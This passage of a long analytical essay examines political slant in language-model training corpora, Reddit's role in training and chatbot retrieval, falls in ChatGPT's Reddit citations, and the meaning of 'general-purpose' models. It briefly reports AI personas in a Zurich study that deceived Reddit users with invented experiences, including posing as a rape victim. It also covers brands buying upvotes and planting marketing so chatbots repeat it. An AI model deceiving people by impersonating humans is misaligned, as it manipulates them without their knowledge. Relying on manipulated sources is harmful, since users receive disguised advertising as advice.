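In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a score of (839 − 217) ÷ (839 + 217), or 0.59. Scores range from −1, if every document with a position was against, to 1, if every one was in favour. The table gives scores calculated from the researchers' counts for the corpora that depend least and most on Reddit.

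| Policy | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger environmental protection | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| More social welfare | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy (trade, alliances) | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Restrictive financial policy (budget cuts) | −0.41 | −0.47 |
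| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | −0.49 | −0.47 |

The researchers count support for the first four policies as left-leaning and support for the last four as right-leaning. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.997. Dolma 3 leaned the same way on every issue, but its scores correlated less closely with the other two, at about 0.95. It differed significantly from each of them in how strongly its documents favoured an open foreign policy and opposed free markets.

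Some of this similarity may come from the measurement. GPT-5.4 mini labelled all the corpora, so if it tended to mistake opposition to environmental rules for support, it would have done so in all of them. On 200 human-labelled documents, 78% of its "support" and "oppose" labels were correct on average across the eight issues, but only 69% were correct on law and order.

### Whether Reddit explains the slant

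A corpus can lean left even when it is built without Reddit's votes, as RefinedWeb was. Of the documents that the classifier labelled political, 69% were left-leaning in RefinedWeb, only slightly less than the 72% in the Pile.

Even if Reddit caused that whole gap, its effect would be modest. If half of the Pile's political documents came from the parts connected with Reddit, and the other half had the same mix as RefinedWeb, the half connected with Reddit would have to be 74% left-leaning to bring the total to 72%.

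Reliance on Reddit alone doesn't explain Dolma 3's political slant either. Its developers used a filter trained partly on Reddit answers, yet 64% of its political documents were left-leaning, a smaller share than in RefinedWeb. The closest match in policy scores was also between the corpus that relied most on Reddit and the one that did not rely on it.

The Allen Institute for AI selected web pages more strictly for midtraining than for pretraining, so the two stages can be compared within one developer's work. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the institute applied DCLM's classifier for OLMo 2's midtraining and kept about two-thirds of the web pages. By Ceron and colleagues' counts, OLMo 2's pretraining text had 2.8 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, and its midtraining text had 3.1. For OLMo 3, the ratio fell from 1.77 to 1.66. Stricter filtering with a classifier that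 learned from Reddit answers therefore had no consistent effect on the ratio, although both midtraining mixtures also contained many other new sources.

These comparisons can't rule out a larger effect, because the corpora differ in many ways besides their use of Reddit. The Pile contains books, court opinions and patents, and its text ends in 2020, while Dolma 3 includes web pages up to the end of 2024. If the Pile's books lean further right than ordinary web pages, they could offset part of any leftward effect from Reddit's voters. The difference in dates could matter too, because the issues people argued about changed between 2020 and 2024.

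The most likely explanation is that most of the slant comes from the political writing available on the English-language web, and some from where the classifier's category boundaries fall. Reddit may also affect the slant in the Pile, and perhaps in WebText, but the size and direction of its effect are unknown.

### Correlations between corpora and models

Ceron and colleagues also tested whether models took the same positions as their training text. They used 239 policy statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries compare parties. They combined six versions of each statement (including paraphrases and a negation) with 12 sets of instructions to make 72 prompts for each statement, and each model answered every prompt 30 times. They then turned the answers into a score from −1 to 1 for each of the eight policies and compared these scores with those for the corpus.

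| Model | Training text | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, after example answers | Example answers | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2, base | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia, base | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average over all seven comparisons in the study was 0.88, but five of the seven involved versions of OLMo 3. Pythia's interval includes zero, so its result is compatible with no relationship. Pythia also gave many invalid answers, as base models often do with questionnaires. It is the only one of the three models whose pretraining corpus relied heavily on Reddit's votes, so the experiment provides the least evidence about the model most relevant to this section.

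Each correlation is based on only eight points, which fall into two groups. In every corpus, the documents mostly favoured the four left-leaning policies and opposed the four right-leaning ones. A model that gave all four left-leaning policies the same mild support (0.1) and all four right-leaning ones the same mild opposition (−0.1) would have scores that correlated at 0.91 with RefinedWeb's, even though it made no distinction between, say, environmental protection and foreign policy. Falcon 2's actual correlation was 0.88. Correlations of this size show that a model and its corpus lean the same way, but they are weak evidence that the model learned how strongly its corpus favoured each policy.

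The correlations also can't show which corpus a model learned from. Because RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997, any model that correlates with RefinedWeb at 0.88 must correlate with the Pile at 0.84 to 0.91. Falcon 2 would therefore have appeared to reflect the Pile almost as well as its own training text. Falcon 2 also isn't free of Reddit, since Ceron and colleagues list Reddit text among its other training sources.

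The researchers say that they found an association and did not show that changing the data would change a model's positions. The small-scale experiments with partisan text are better evidence of cause, but they can't show how much of an ordinary model's slant comes from pretraining.

Post-training is another possible source of political slant. Only 2.6% of the example answers used to post-train OLMo 3 were political, but those were much more lopsided than any of the pretraining corpora. On five of the eight policies, they favoured the left-leaning side significantly more strongly than the pretraining and midtraining text did. The base model already leaned the same way on the issues, so post-training probably strengthened an existing tendency. It could account for some of the liberal shift in certain assistants' answers to pollsters' questions, whatever Reddit contributed earlier.

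### Opinions on US Supreme Court cases

Matches were weaker on narrower questions. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) compared eight post-trained models with five corpora on 32 Supreme Court cases, covering subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. At least 1,500 Americans had given their views on each case in earlier surveys. For example, 77% of Republicans but only 29% of Democrats agreed that states could not ban religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic.

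The researchers searched each corpus for keywords and the names of the parties in each case. In Dolma, an earlier corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, they found between 57 and about 2,000 documents per case. Llama 3 70B then rated how strongly each document supported the court's decision, from 1 to 5. The models answered each survey question 30 times, with varied wording and option order.

Two versions of OLMo had correlations of 0.63 and 0.57 with Dolma, their training corpus. Most models showed no significant correlation with the survey respondents, whether Democrats, Republicans or the public as a whole. Llama 3 70B was an exception, with a correlation of 0.48 with Democrats. Its correlation with RedPajama, a corpus similar to its own training text, was 0.53, a difference small enough to be chance.

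This supports the idea that models resemble web text more than the public, but the source of the resemblance is again hard to identify. All but two of the models correlated with Dolma, RedPajama and a third web corpus, OSCAR. These models included GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI has not disclosed. The method may also favour a match, because a language model, Llama, rated the documents. If Llama's own opinions affected its ratings, the corpora would appear to share the views of language models in general. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a person's, which is good agreement but does not rule out this bias.

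Xu and colleagues found that the Pile and C4, a web corpus that Google filtered with simple rules, resembled the other three corpora less closely. Reddit's votes can't explain why both differed, since C4 did not use them. The result also qualifies Ceron and colleagues' finding that corpora are nearly interchangeable. Corpora may have similar slants on broad questions, such as whether to expand welfare, but differ on the details of a particular law.

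### An experiment that could settle the question

To isolate Reddit's effect, a developer would have to train identical models on pages above the 3-karma threshold, pages just below it, and pages selected without Reddit. A fourth corpus of pages chosen by a Reddit-trained filter would test whether votes also have an indirect effect. All four corpora would need to cover the same dates, and several training runs on each would show how much the models' political positions vary by chance.

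The developer would also have to decide whether to match the corpora by subject. Reddit's voters might favour left-leaning articles about taxation over right-leaning ones, or they might choose more articles about climate change and fewer about taxation. Matching the subjects would isolate the first effect but remove the second, so a full answer requires both matched and unmatched corpora.

An easier first step would be to compare the corpora without training any models. Ceron and colleagues estimated RefinedWeb's ratio at between 2.17 and 2.38 from a sample of about 200,000 documents. With two samples of that size, a difference of about 7% between the ratios would be statistically significant. If pages above and below the threshold had nearly the same ratio, there would be little reason to expect the votes to affect a model's general political lean.

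No published study appears to have run the full experiment, though several have come close:

| Study | What changed between the models | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) | Researchers removed one part of the Pile at a time, including OpenWebText2 | It measured question answering, and Pile-CC's Reddit-trained filter stayed in place |
| *DataDecide* (2025) | Researchers trained models on 25 corpora, including Dolma 1.7 with and without its Reddit posts | It removed what Reddit users wrote, not pages they voted for |

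Li and colleagues also came close to this test when they compared quality filters, including one trained only on OpenWebText2, but they reported task scores and no measure of political opinion.

A university group with a large computing grant could afford to run this comparison. *Dolma* (2024) made similar comparisons during corpus development, changing one choice at a time and training models with 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens. The models from *DataDecide* are public, with three training runs for each corpus and size, so anyone could already test them for political differences. Small base models would probably give as many invalid answers to a questionnaire as Pythia did, so a better test would be to have them complete ordinary sentences, as researchers did with GPT-2.

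## Reddit as a licensed and cited source for chatbots

WebText contained pages that Reddit users had linked to, but not the users' own posts. Reddit now sells AI companies access to the posts themselves. Developers can include them in a training corpus, and chatbots can use them through retrieval. When a user asks a question, the chatbot searches for a relevant thread, adds text from it to the model's prompt, and often links to it in the answer.

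Only training changes the model itself. If ChatGPT fetches a thread about dishwashers for one user, the thread affects that answer but not the model's parameters. If Reddit then deletes the thread, later answers can't draw on it, but a model trained on the thread keeps whatever it learned until its developer trains it again. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) points out that the sources a model learned from and the sources it looks up are not necessarily the same.

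### Licences with Google and OpenAI

Reddit announced a licensing agreement with Google in February 2024, the day it filed to go public. The *Columbia Journalism Review* reports that Google pays $60 million a year for real-time access to Reddit's forums, and gives an estimate of about $70 million a year for a similar agreement with OpenAI. The users who wrote the posts receive none of this money. The two agreements total roughly $32 million a quarter, which is plausible because Reddit earned $48 million from sources other than advertising in its latest quarter, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026).

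Reddit and OpenAI (2024) announced a deal on 16 May without disclosing a sum. The deal gives OpenAI access to Reddit's Data API, which delivers posts to other companies' software as people write them. The stated purpose is to help OpenAI's tools understand and display Reddit content, especially on recent topics. In return, Reddit can build features on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI becomes an advertising partner.

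The announcement of OpenAI's licensing deal with Reddit mostly describes retrieval and doesn't mention pretraining. But OpenAI says elsewhere that information from its partners can help train its models, as Suganthan Mohanadasan, who studies ChatGPT's searches, notes in *Reddit fell out of ChatGPT's citations, not out of the model*. He concludes that outsiders can't tell how OpenAI divides the licensed posts between training and search. Reddit's discussions had also been on the public web for nearly two decades before the deal, so earlier models could have learned from them without a licence.

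### Lawsuits over scraping

Reddit has sued companies that it accuses of taking posts without permission. In its case against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, it alleges that the company's bots visited its site 100,000 times. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that Judge Trina Thompson found that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic and sent the five claims back to a state court. Her ruling decided which court should hear the claims, not whether Anthropic broke the agreement. Rijo asks whether a website's terms could now outrank copyright in such cases, which would help Reddit because its users write the posts.

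Reddit filed the other suit in October 2025 against several data-scraping companies and Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine. MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) describes the allegation that Perplexity and SerpApi, one of the scrapers, wrongly obtained copyrighted posts from Google's search results. On 31 July 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan largely refused to dismiss the case, as Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reported. The case was still going in November, when Perplexity gave up trying to hire a law firm that had once represented Reddit.

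In Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), Mike Masnick objected to the second suit. His objection has some merit, because anyone can see these posts in Google's results. If Reddit wins, developers who can't afford a licence may lose a source that Google and OpenAI keep. How much a chatbot draws on Reddit could then depend on what its maker can pay.

### The fall in ChatGPT's citations

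In August 2026 many outlets reported that ChatGPT had almost stopped citing Reddit. Most of them relied on one company, Promptwatch, which sells software that tracks how chatbots mention brands by automatically running prompts and recording the answers. Promptwatch's *Top ChatGPT Citations by Domain* counts only answers for which ChatGPT searched the web. Willison (2026) points out in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale* that the figures cover only prompts that Promptwatch tracks. Since Promptwatch's customers are interested in brands, those prompts probably include more questions about products than about topics such as religion.

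Reddit's share was steady from 18 July to 7 August, then fell in two steps.

| Dates in 2026 | Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations | Share of ChatGPT's searches limited to one website |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July to 7 August | 3.83% on average | Below about 0.5% |
| 8 August | From the high 3s to the mid 2s | 16.8% |
| 14 to 17 August | 0.52% on average | 16% to 17% |

These are shares of all links in ChatGPT's answers, not of the answers themselves. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Backing Away From Reddit as Reddit Tries to Become OpenAI?* confused the two when it reported that ChatGPT now cites Reddit in about 0.5% of responses. If every answer had ten links, Reddit could appear in up to 38% of answers with a 3.83% share of links, and in up to about 5% with a 0.52% share.

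A popular explanation for the drop in Reddit citations is that ChatGPT, which writes its own search queries before answering, began limiting many more of them to a single website on 8 August (last column of the table). A search limited to the *Runner's World* site, for example, can't return a Reddit thread. But Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained* notes that the larger fall came six days later, when the share of limited searches had barely changed.

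The numbers don't fully explain the first fall in Reddit's share either. On 8 August, ChatGPT's average number of searches per answer rose from 1.08 to 1.83, and unrestricted searches rose from about 1.08 to 1.52 per answer. If every search led to the same number of citations and restricted searches led to none of Reddit, Reddit's share would have fallen to about 3.2%, not to the mid-2% range. Either restricted searches produce more citations than others, or something else changed as well.

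The fall in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit has several possible causes. OpenAI had announced on 6 August that it was updating the model in ChatGPT to be more reliable with facts. Willison found no sign that ChatGPT's standing instructions now discouraged the use of Reddit, but OpenAI hides those instructions. Reddit had also begun requiring a login for the older version of its site in July, which could make threads harder for software to read. Promptwatch has not ruled out a fault in its own data collection. Over the same period, it found that Reddit's citations fell by 11% in Google's AI Overviews and 31% in its AI Mode, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). A problem on Reddit's side might affect every chatbot, so these smaller falls suggest that most of ChatGPT's drop was due to something specific to ChatGPT or to how Promptwatch tracks it.

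OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's questions. *The internet's most-cited source vanished from ChatGPT in four days*, a blog post by the marketing agency Something Inc., says OpenAI told reporters that it sets no fixed level of visibility for any site and that ChatGPT still cites Reddit. The post doesn't name the reporters and places an earlier fall in the wrong year, so it is weak evidence of an official statement. ChatGPT does still cite Reddit, though. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes an answer for which ChatGPT searched ten years of one subreddit and took six of its eight citations from there.

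Reddit's share had also dropped in September 2025, and trackers disagreed about how far. Klonick and DiResta report a fall from roughly 10% to 2%. Profound, another tracking company, measured 1.8% in June and 1.2% in October, according to Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025). One possible explanation was a change at Google, which had just stopped letting software request 100 search results at once. Reddit threads often rank too low to appear in the first 10 or 20, so companies that supply search results to chatbots may have stopped retrieving them. Semrush, a search marketing company, doubted that this explained the whole fall and suggested that OpenAI had also rebalanced its sources. The share later recovered.

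Other sources have had such swings too. Crowe (2026) reported in November, in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*, that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers had fallen by up to 90% while the publishers' Google rankings stayed stable.

### Reddit's influence beyond citations

A chatbot can retrieve a page without citing it. *Why ChatGPT Cites One Page Over Another (Study of 1.4M Prompts)* (Linehan, 2026) examined the pages that an earlier version of ChatGPT retrieved for 1.4 million prompts. About 16 million of the 47 million results came through a separate Reddit feed, probably a direct connection to Reddit's data. ChatGPT cited only 1.9% of those, compared with 88% of the results from ordinary web searches, which also returned some Reddit threads.

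The data doesn't establish Linehan's inference that ChatGPT uses Reddit to understand a topic and then credits other sites, though it may be true. ChatGPT first gets a page's title, address and sometimes a short extract, and it may never have opened most of the Reddit threads. The citation share is therefore an uncertain guide to how much Reddit affects even answers that involve a search.

It is an even poorer guide to what the model learned in training. Mohanadasan compared brands that ChatGPT named in its own first search query with brands that appeared only in the search results. The first group appeared in 68.9% of final answers and the second in 2.1%. This suggests that ChatGPT often has a shortlist before it searches, though the gap may be partly because search results mention many brands that don't suit the question. Reddit could have contributed to those shortlists through training,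 but so could reviews, advertisements and news, and Mohanadasan says nobody can trace a recommendation to particular comments.

### Choices of source that users can't see

Klonick and DiResta use the term "invisible source skew" for the gradual effect of companies' routine decisions about which sources to retrieve, maintain or buy. Each decision may make technical or commercial sense, but together they can change what hundreds of millions of people read without anyone announcing it. Newspapers and libraries have also always selected material, but readers could usually see which institution had chosen it.

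Their other examples cover both routes. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's software writes, appeared not to have updated any article between 24 April and August 2026, although one analysis estimated that AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times. In August, Google bid $10 million and won a bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' internal records, including about 100 million emails. Google said the data would help improve its products and AI models. Companies still in business seldom sell their emails, so a model could learn about office life disproportionately from firms that failed.

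Klonick and DiResta's argument is strong on secrecy. OpenAI published WebText's 3-karma rule, which let outsiders rebuild the corpus and study it, but nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for the rules that decide which threads ChatGPT fetches. Klonick and DiResta have less evidence about the effect on users, because a change in citations doesn't show that the advice changed. To find out, a researcher could save the answers to a fixed set of questions every week and compare their content before and after a shift in sources. Some answers might improve with less use of Reddit. Google's AI search once recommended glue for keeping cheese on a pizza, an idea that came from a Reddit post.

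### Popular comments and bought votes

Votes still help determine which Reddit users a reader hears from. *Reddit AI Search Picks Already-Popular Comments, Audit Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports on an audit in which Reddit's own AI search was more likely to select formal, highly upvoted comments and less likely to select language about personal experience. Gururangan and colleagues' copy of GPT-3's quality filter had also given personal writing lower scores. The audit doesn't show that the tool selects comments because they are popular, since clear, well-organised comments might be more likely both to get upvotes and to be selected. ChatGPT and Google may also select comments differently.

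Companies have a reason to manipulate those votes. According to Bloomberg's reporting in Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), brands are planting disguised marketing on Reddit so that chatbots will mention them. Novaknown collected sellers' advertised prices in November 2026:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One upvote | $0.02 |
| One new account | $0.093 |
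| One account registered in 2022 | $0.555 |
| One custom comment from an older account | $0.20 |

Novaknown estimates that about 40 cents' worth of upvotes would lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote. The estimate is based on an advertised price, which doesn't show whether the votes would survive Reddit's checks or whether a chatbot would then repeat the post. Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, but it asks for proof that a person runs an account only if it already suspects a bot. Its rules also allow people to write posts with AI.

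Researchers at the University of Zurich showed how hard such posts can be to spot. Over about four months, their AI personas posted 1,783 comments on r/changemyview, a debating forum, and received 137 of the awards that users give to replies that change their minds. The people they argued with reportedly didn't notice that the personas were AI. Some personas claimed made-up experiences, including one that posed as a rape victim.

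People were buying Reddit votes before chatbots began drawing on the site. In 2017, while WebText's links were still accumulating, a Forbes journalist paid an agency $200 to promote a fake story on Reddit. A new post starts with its author's own upvote, so it needed only two more to reach WebText's threshold, which would cost four cents at today's advertised prices. The incentive to buy votes was weaker then, because few people could have known that a developer would use karma to choose training text. Now that brands know chatbots draw on Reddit, its votes and comments are a less reliable record of what its users think. A survey of Reddit's users can't correct for this, because it doesn't count fake accounts.

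### Reddit's case for human judgement

Reddit argues that AI needs its users. It has a financial interest in this argument, since it sells both their posts and the advertising beside them. Jen Wong, Reddit's chief operating officer, spoke about the importance of human connection on the site in a November interview with Euronews, *‘The taste layer of the internet’* (2026). Reddit said in August that the fall in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit had no meaningful impact on its business, because chatbots send it little of its traffic.

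Klonick and DiResta, who have no such interest, also value Reddit as one of the last large, open collections of mostly human conversation. They mention people comparing their experiences of chemotherapy. A model can learn what chemotherapy is like only from patients, few of whom write for newspapers or encyclopedias. The Reddit search audit found that the company's own tool tended to pass over the language of personal experience, which is awkward for Reddit.

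Reddit's unrepresentative user base matters mainly on subjects where groups differ, as it does when Reddit text is used for training. If several hundred owners report that a dishwasher leaks, their ages and politics hardly affect the value of the warning. But renters and homeowners may disagree about whether a city should build more housing, and an answer drawn from the most popular comments could present one group's view as the general opinion.

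## What it means to call such a model general-purpose

A general-purpose model can do many different kinds of task. This property, task generality, is easy to confuse with representativeness, which is how closely a sample matches a stated population. A program that can only answer one survey question is representative of American adults on that question if its answers come in the same proportions as theirs. Another program might translate, summarise and write poems, but always write like people from one small town.

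### What OpenAI claimed for GPT-2

Radford and colleagues claimed progress only towards models that can do many tasks. They described the AI systems of 2019 as narrow experts and hoped to move towards "competent generalists", which would eventually not need a hand-labelled dataset for each new task. They therefore wanted a corpus "as large and diverse" as possible, and by diverse they meant covering a range of subjects and contexts. They did not claim that WebText represented any group of people.

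They tested the largest version of GPT-2 on several tasks without training it further for any of them. (The scores without a percentage sign use three different 100-point scales.)

| Task | GPT-2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 55 | 89 for people |
| Working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 70.7% | 50% for guessing |
| Summarising news articles | 21.4 | 21.0 for three random sentences from the article |
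| Translating English into French | 5 | Slightly more for replacing each word with its French equivalent |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 4.1% | 30% to 50% for systems that could look up documents |

GPT-2 could attempt all of these tasks, which was new, but it did most of them badly. Radford and colleagues say that without further training it was far from usable in practice, and that it was undoubtedly no better than chance on many other practical tasks.

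The tasks a model learns also depend on the habits of the people who wrote its corpus. To get a summary from GPT-2, the researchers added "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after the article. Without it, the summarisation score fell from 21.4 to 15.0. GPT-2 had evidently learned that a summary often follows this abbreviation, which it could not have learned from a corpus that lacked it.

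None of these tests measured representativeness. The closest one measured how well GPT-2 predicted text from eight other collections, and GPT-2 beat all earlier models on seven. But four of the eight come from Wikipedia, two from newspapers and two from books, so the results are weak evidence of how well GPT-2 predicts ordinary people's letters, messages or conversation. To measure representativeness, OpenAI would have had to choose a population, such as English-speaking adults, and collect language from different groups within it. It could then have compared how well GPT-2 predicted each group's words, adjusting for how hard each kind of writing is to predict.

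### WebText as an archivist would see it

Archivists usually decide what a collection is for before they decide what goes into it. Jo and Gebru compare this practice with how AI developers gather data, using WebText as a case study. They place collections on a scale from laissez-faire, where developers take whatever is available with little supervision, to interventionist, where curators choose material to suit a stated purpose.

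The Hoover archives in California are an example of the interventionist approach. A mission statement sets the subjects, and a more detailed policy says where to look and what to leave out. Archivists then judge whether each group of documents is relevant, rare and authentic, and staff can still discard individual items while indexing. Jo and Gebru do not think either end of the scale is always better.

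They class WebText as laissez-faire because OpenAI did little beyond applying the 3-karma threshold and blocking some subreddits. They also say the threshold could be seen as arbitrary, since studies have found that bot and spurious votes make upvotes a doubtful sign of popularity or quality.

OpenAI's stated motive was to train a model that could do many tasks. Jo and Gebru infer three more:

- Public web pages are quick and cheap to collect.
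- Recent web pages are likely to resemble the tests that researchers use, since many of those also come from the web.
- AI researchers already know Reddit, so OpenAI would not have to justify using it at length.

The first is well supported, since Radford and colleagues say that sorting the web by hand would have been exceptionally expensive. The second is more doubtful because OpenAI removed every Wikipedia page from WebText, which made it less similar to four of the eight collections in the prediction test. The third is plausible, but no direct evidence supports it.

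Jo and Gebru distinguish a hard limit on WebText from a softer one. The hard limit is that every document had to be on a public web page with a working link, which excluded private letters and untranscribed conversations no matter who chose the links. The softer limit is that Reddit's users chose the links, and those users were disproportionately young, male and urban. OpenAI could have reduced that bias by also taking links from other sites.

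### Two mission statements

Jo and Gebru suggest publishing a mission statement with WebText, and they wrote an example. It gives the corpus's size and source, and says that the aim was to improve GPT-2 by collecting a large amount of language from many contexts. It also limits WebText to research on language models and rules out commercial use. The statement would tell anyone looking for a sample of American opinion, or text for a customer service product, that WebText was not built for those purposes.

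Jo and Gebru's example is also incomplete, which shows how hard it is for outsiders to document a corpus. They describe the karma threshold and the removal of Wikipedia links as OpenAI's only interventions, omitting the subreddit blocklist they mention elsewhere. They also assume that WebText is mostly English because Reddit is, although Radford and colleagues say they deliberately removed pages in other languages. Jo and Gebru note that OpenAI did not say which subreddits it had used or when it had collected the links. They recommend that developers record each decision as they make it, which would prevent such gaps.

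Jo and Gebru propose covering American English more fully by adding a second, complementary dataset of everyday language from people who seldom write online. The dataset would have its own mission statement, and its purpose would be to add these people's expressions, interests, beliefs and grammar to what models learn. They identify five gaps to fill: older generations, women, people with poor internet access, rural Americans, and immigrant neighbourhoods where English is not the main language.

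Some of the material may already exist in community archives, which groups run to preserve their own records. For the rest, the project could send recording kits or staff to rural and multi-ethnic areas and interview people on a range of subjects. Full-time staff would do the work under a code of ethics, and committees with outside experts would decide on sensitive material.

Jo and Gebru acknowledge that this would be expensive, and suggest that institutions share the cost. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how well archival methods work at the scale of AI datasets. People speak about 150 words a minute, so an hour of interviews produces about 9,000 words, or 50 kilobytes of text. At that rate, adding 1% to WebText's 40 gigabytes would take about 8,000 hours of speech, and matching it would take about 800,000. A much smaller collection would still be useful for checking how well a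 model predicts the speakers' language, since 100 hours of interviews contain about 900,000 words.

They are also concerned that selective collection gives curators power over whose language counts, and that political or social pressure could influence curators' choices. But they argue that several layers of review spread this power more widely than leaving the decisions to a single engineer. This defence is reasonable, but review does not guarantee a balanced collection. Gururangan and colleagues point out that archives have often favoured the voices of colonisers over those of the people they colonised.

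### Why a larger corpus can be just as biased

Bender and colleagues argue that size does not guarantee diversity, so even an archive as large as Common Crawl may not reflect how people in general see the world. They warn that treating such text as representative of all humanity can entrench views that are already dominant.

Statistics supports their main point, because a larger sample from a skewed corpus gives a more precise estimate without correcting the skew. In the commuting example from the start, 60% of the country's workers would write "car", but only 42% of the sentences in the corpus contain it because city-dwellers wrote most of them. In a random sample of 1,000 sentences from that corpus, the share would usually be within 3 percentage points of 42%. In a sample of a million, it would usually be within 0.1 points of 42%, which is still far from 60%.

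A larger corpus can still increase the range of views a model can express without making its default view more representative. A group that writes 0.1% of a corpus supplies 8,000 documents if the corpus has 8 million, and 800,000 if it has 800 million. The group's share is the same, so the model's default view may not change, but the model has far more examples to draw on when a prompt asks for that group's perspective.

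A site can also grow while driving some people away, and those who leave contribute less to later training data. Bender and colleagues cite research that found cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but left the accounts that sent the threats active.

Even a large training corpus goes out of date. Social movements change how people talk about a subject, but a model keeps the language of its training text until someone retrains it. GPT-2's corpus contains no links from after December 2017, so even a perfect sample of that year's writing would now misrepresent how people write.

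Bender and colleagues recommend that developers collect only as much text as they can document within their budget. This would make a corpus's gaps easier to find, but following the rule strictly would exclude most of the text that current models learn from. The resulting model would probably handle a narrower range of tasks.

### Whether any corpus can be general-purpose

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that "there is no truly general-purpose corpus". Choosing some text as better than the rest always involves what linguists call a language ideology, a set of often unspoken beliefs about which language is correct or valuable. They argue that the right choice depends on what the model is for. They suggest abandoning the notion of a general-purpose corpus and taking practical steps such as collecting more genres and checking what filters exclude.

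Their school-newspaper experiment does not prove this by itself, since it tested one filter on one kind of writing. The thesis rests mainly on the argument that purposes conflict, which some independent evidence supports. Seo and colleagues' filters, for example, raised models' average scores but lowered their scores on mathematics and code, so a developer who wanted a good mathematics model would have filtered differently from one who wanted a good all-round model.

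Even so, a model trained on a corpus that is not neutral can do many tasks. If the thesis is right, no corpus can both suit every purpose equally well and represent everybody, but a model can still be general-purpose in Radford and colleagues' sense.

### Benchmarks that claim to measure general ability

Task generality is also hard to measure, because any test contains only a selection of tasks. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares such tests to a museum in a Sesame Street book. The museum is supposed to contain everything in the world, and it has rooms for carrots and for things that can tickle you, but the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

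One example Raji and colleagues give is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), which Radford and colleagues had cited as a step towards measuring systems on many tasks. GLUE's creators informally asked other researchers for ideas, received about 30 proposals, and narrowed them down partly for practical reasons, such as licences and whether existing systems left enough room for improvement. The final tasks were all in English and all involved classifying a sentence or a pair of sentences. Raji and colleagues conclude that a good score shows an ability to do those tasks, not a general understanding of language.

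The problem is construct validity, or whether a test measures what people say it measures. In January 2021, Microsoft described one model's better-than-human score on SuperGLUE, a harder version of GLUE with eight tasks, as a milestone toward general AI. Raji and colleagues don't think adding more tasks would solve the problem.

An average score can also hide large differences between people. If a program is right 95% of the time for nine-tenths of its users and 50% of the time for the rest, its overall accuracy is 90.5%. Raji and colleagues recommend separate scores for different groups, audits, and tests that change one detail of an input at a time. Sheng and colleagues ran this last kind of test on GPT-2 by replacing "the man" with "the woman" in the same prompt.

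Their conclusion that benchmarks can't meaningfully measure general ability is probably too strong if it means that scores provide no evidence of it. A model that passes many unrelated tests is more likely to manage a new task than one that passes a single test. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, more constructively proposes that researchers state their assumptions about how test scores relate to an underlying ability and include the uncertainty in their results. People also now use AI assistants for much work that no test designer chose, which is good evidence that the assistants can do a wide range of tasks, but not that they represent the people who use them.

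### The European Union's definition

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can do many different kinds of task competently, and can be built into many other products. The definition does not mention whose language or opinions the model reflects.

In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission decides whether a model is general-purpose mainly by how much computation went into training it, because listing every relevant task would be impractical. This computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic. A model normally qualifies if it took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text.

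The threshold has exceptions in both directions. A program that took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train but only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, while a smaller model can qualify if it competently does a wide range of tasks. Under the guidelines, training on a broad range of text from the internet is also a sign of generality. It is sensible to assume that a model trained this way can do many tasks, but not that it represents a wide range of people.

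### Whether GPT-2 would qualify

The guidelines give a formula for estimating the computation that a language model needs:

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-2's largest version has 1.5 billion parameters. At about four characters per token, WebText's 40 gigabytes contain roughly 10 billion tokens. OpenAI didn't publish how many passes over this text it used to train GPT-2. *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (Thomas, 2026) estimates about 42 and mentions another estimate that implies about 60, but warns that both figures are uncertain.

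| Passes over WebText | Training tokens | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 420 billion | 3.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP |
| 60 | 600 billion | 5.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP |
| About 1,100 | 11 trillion | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |

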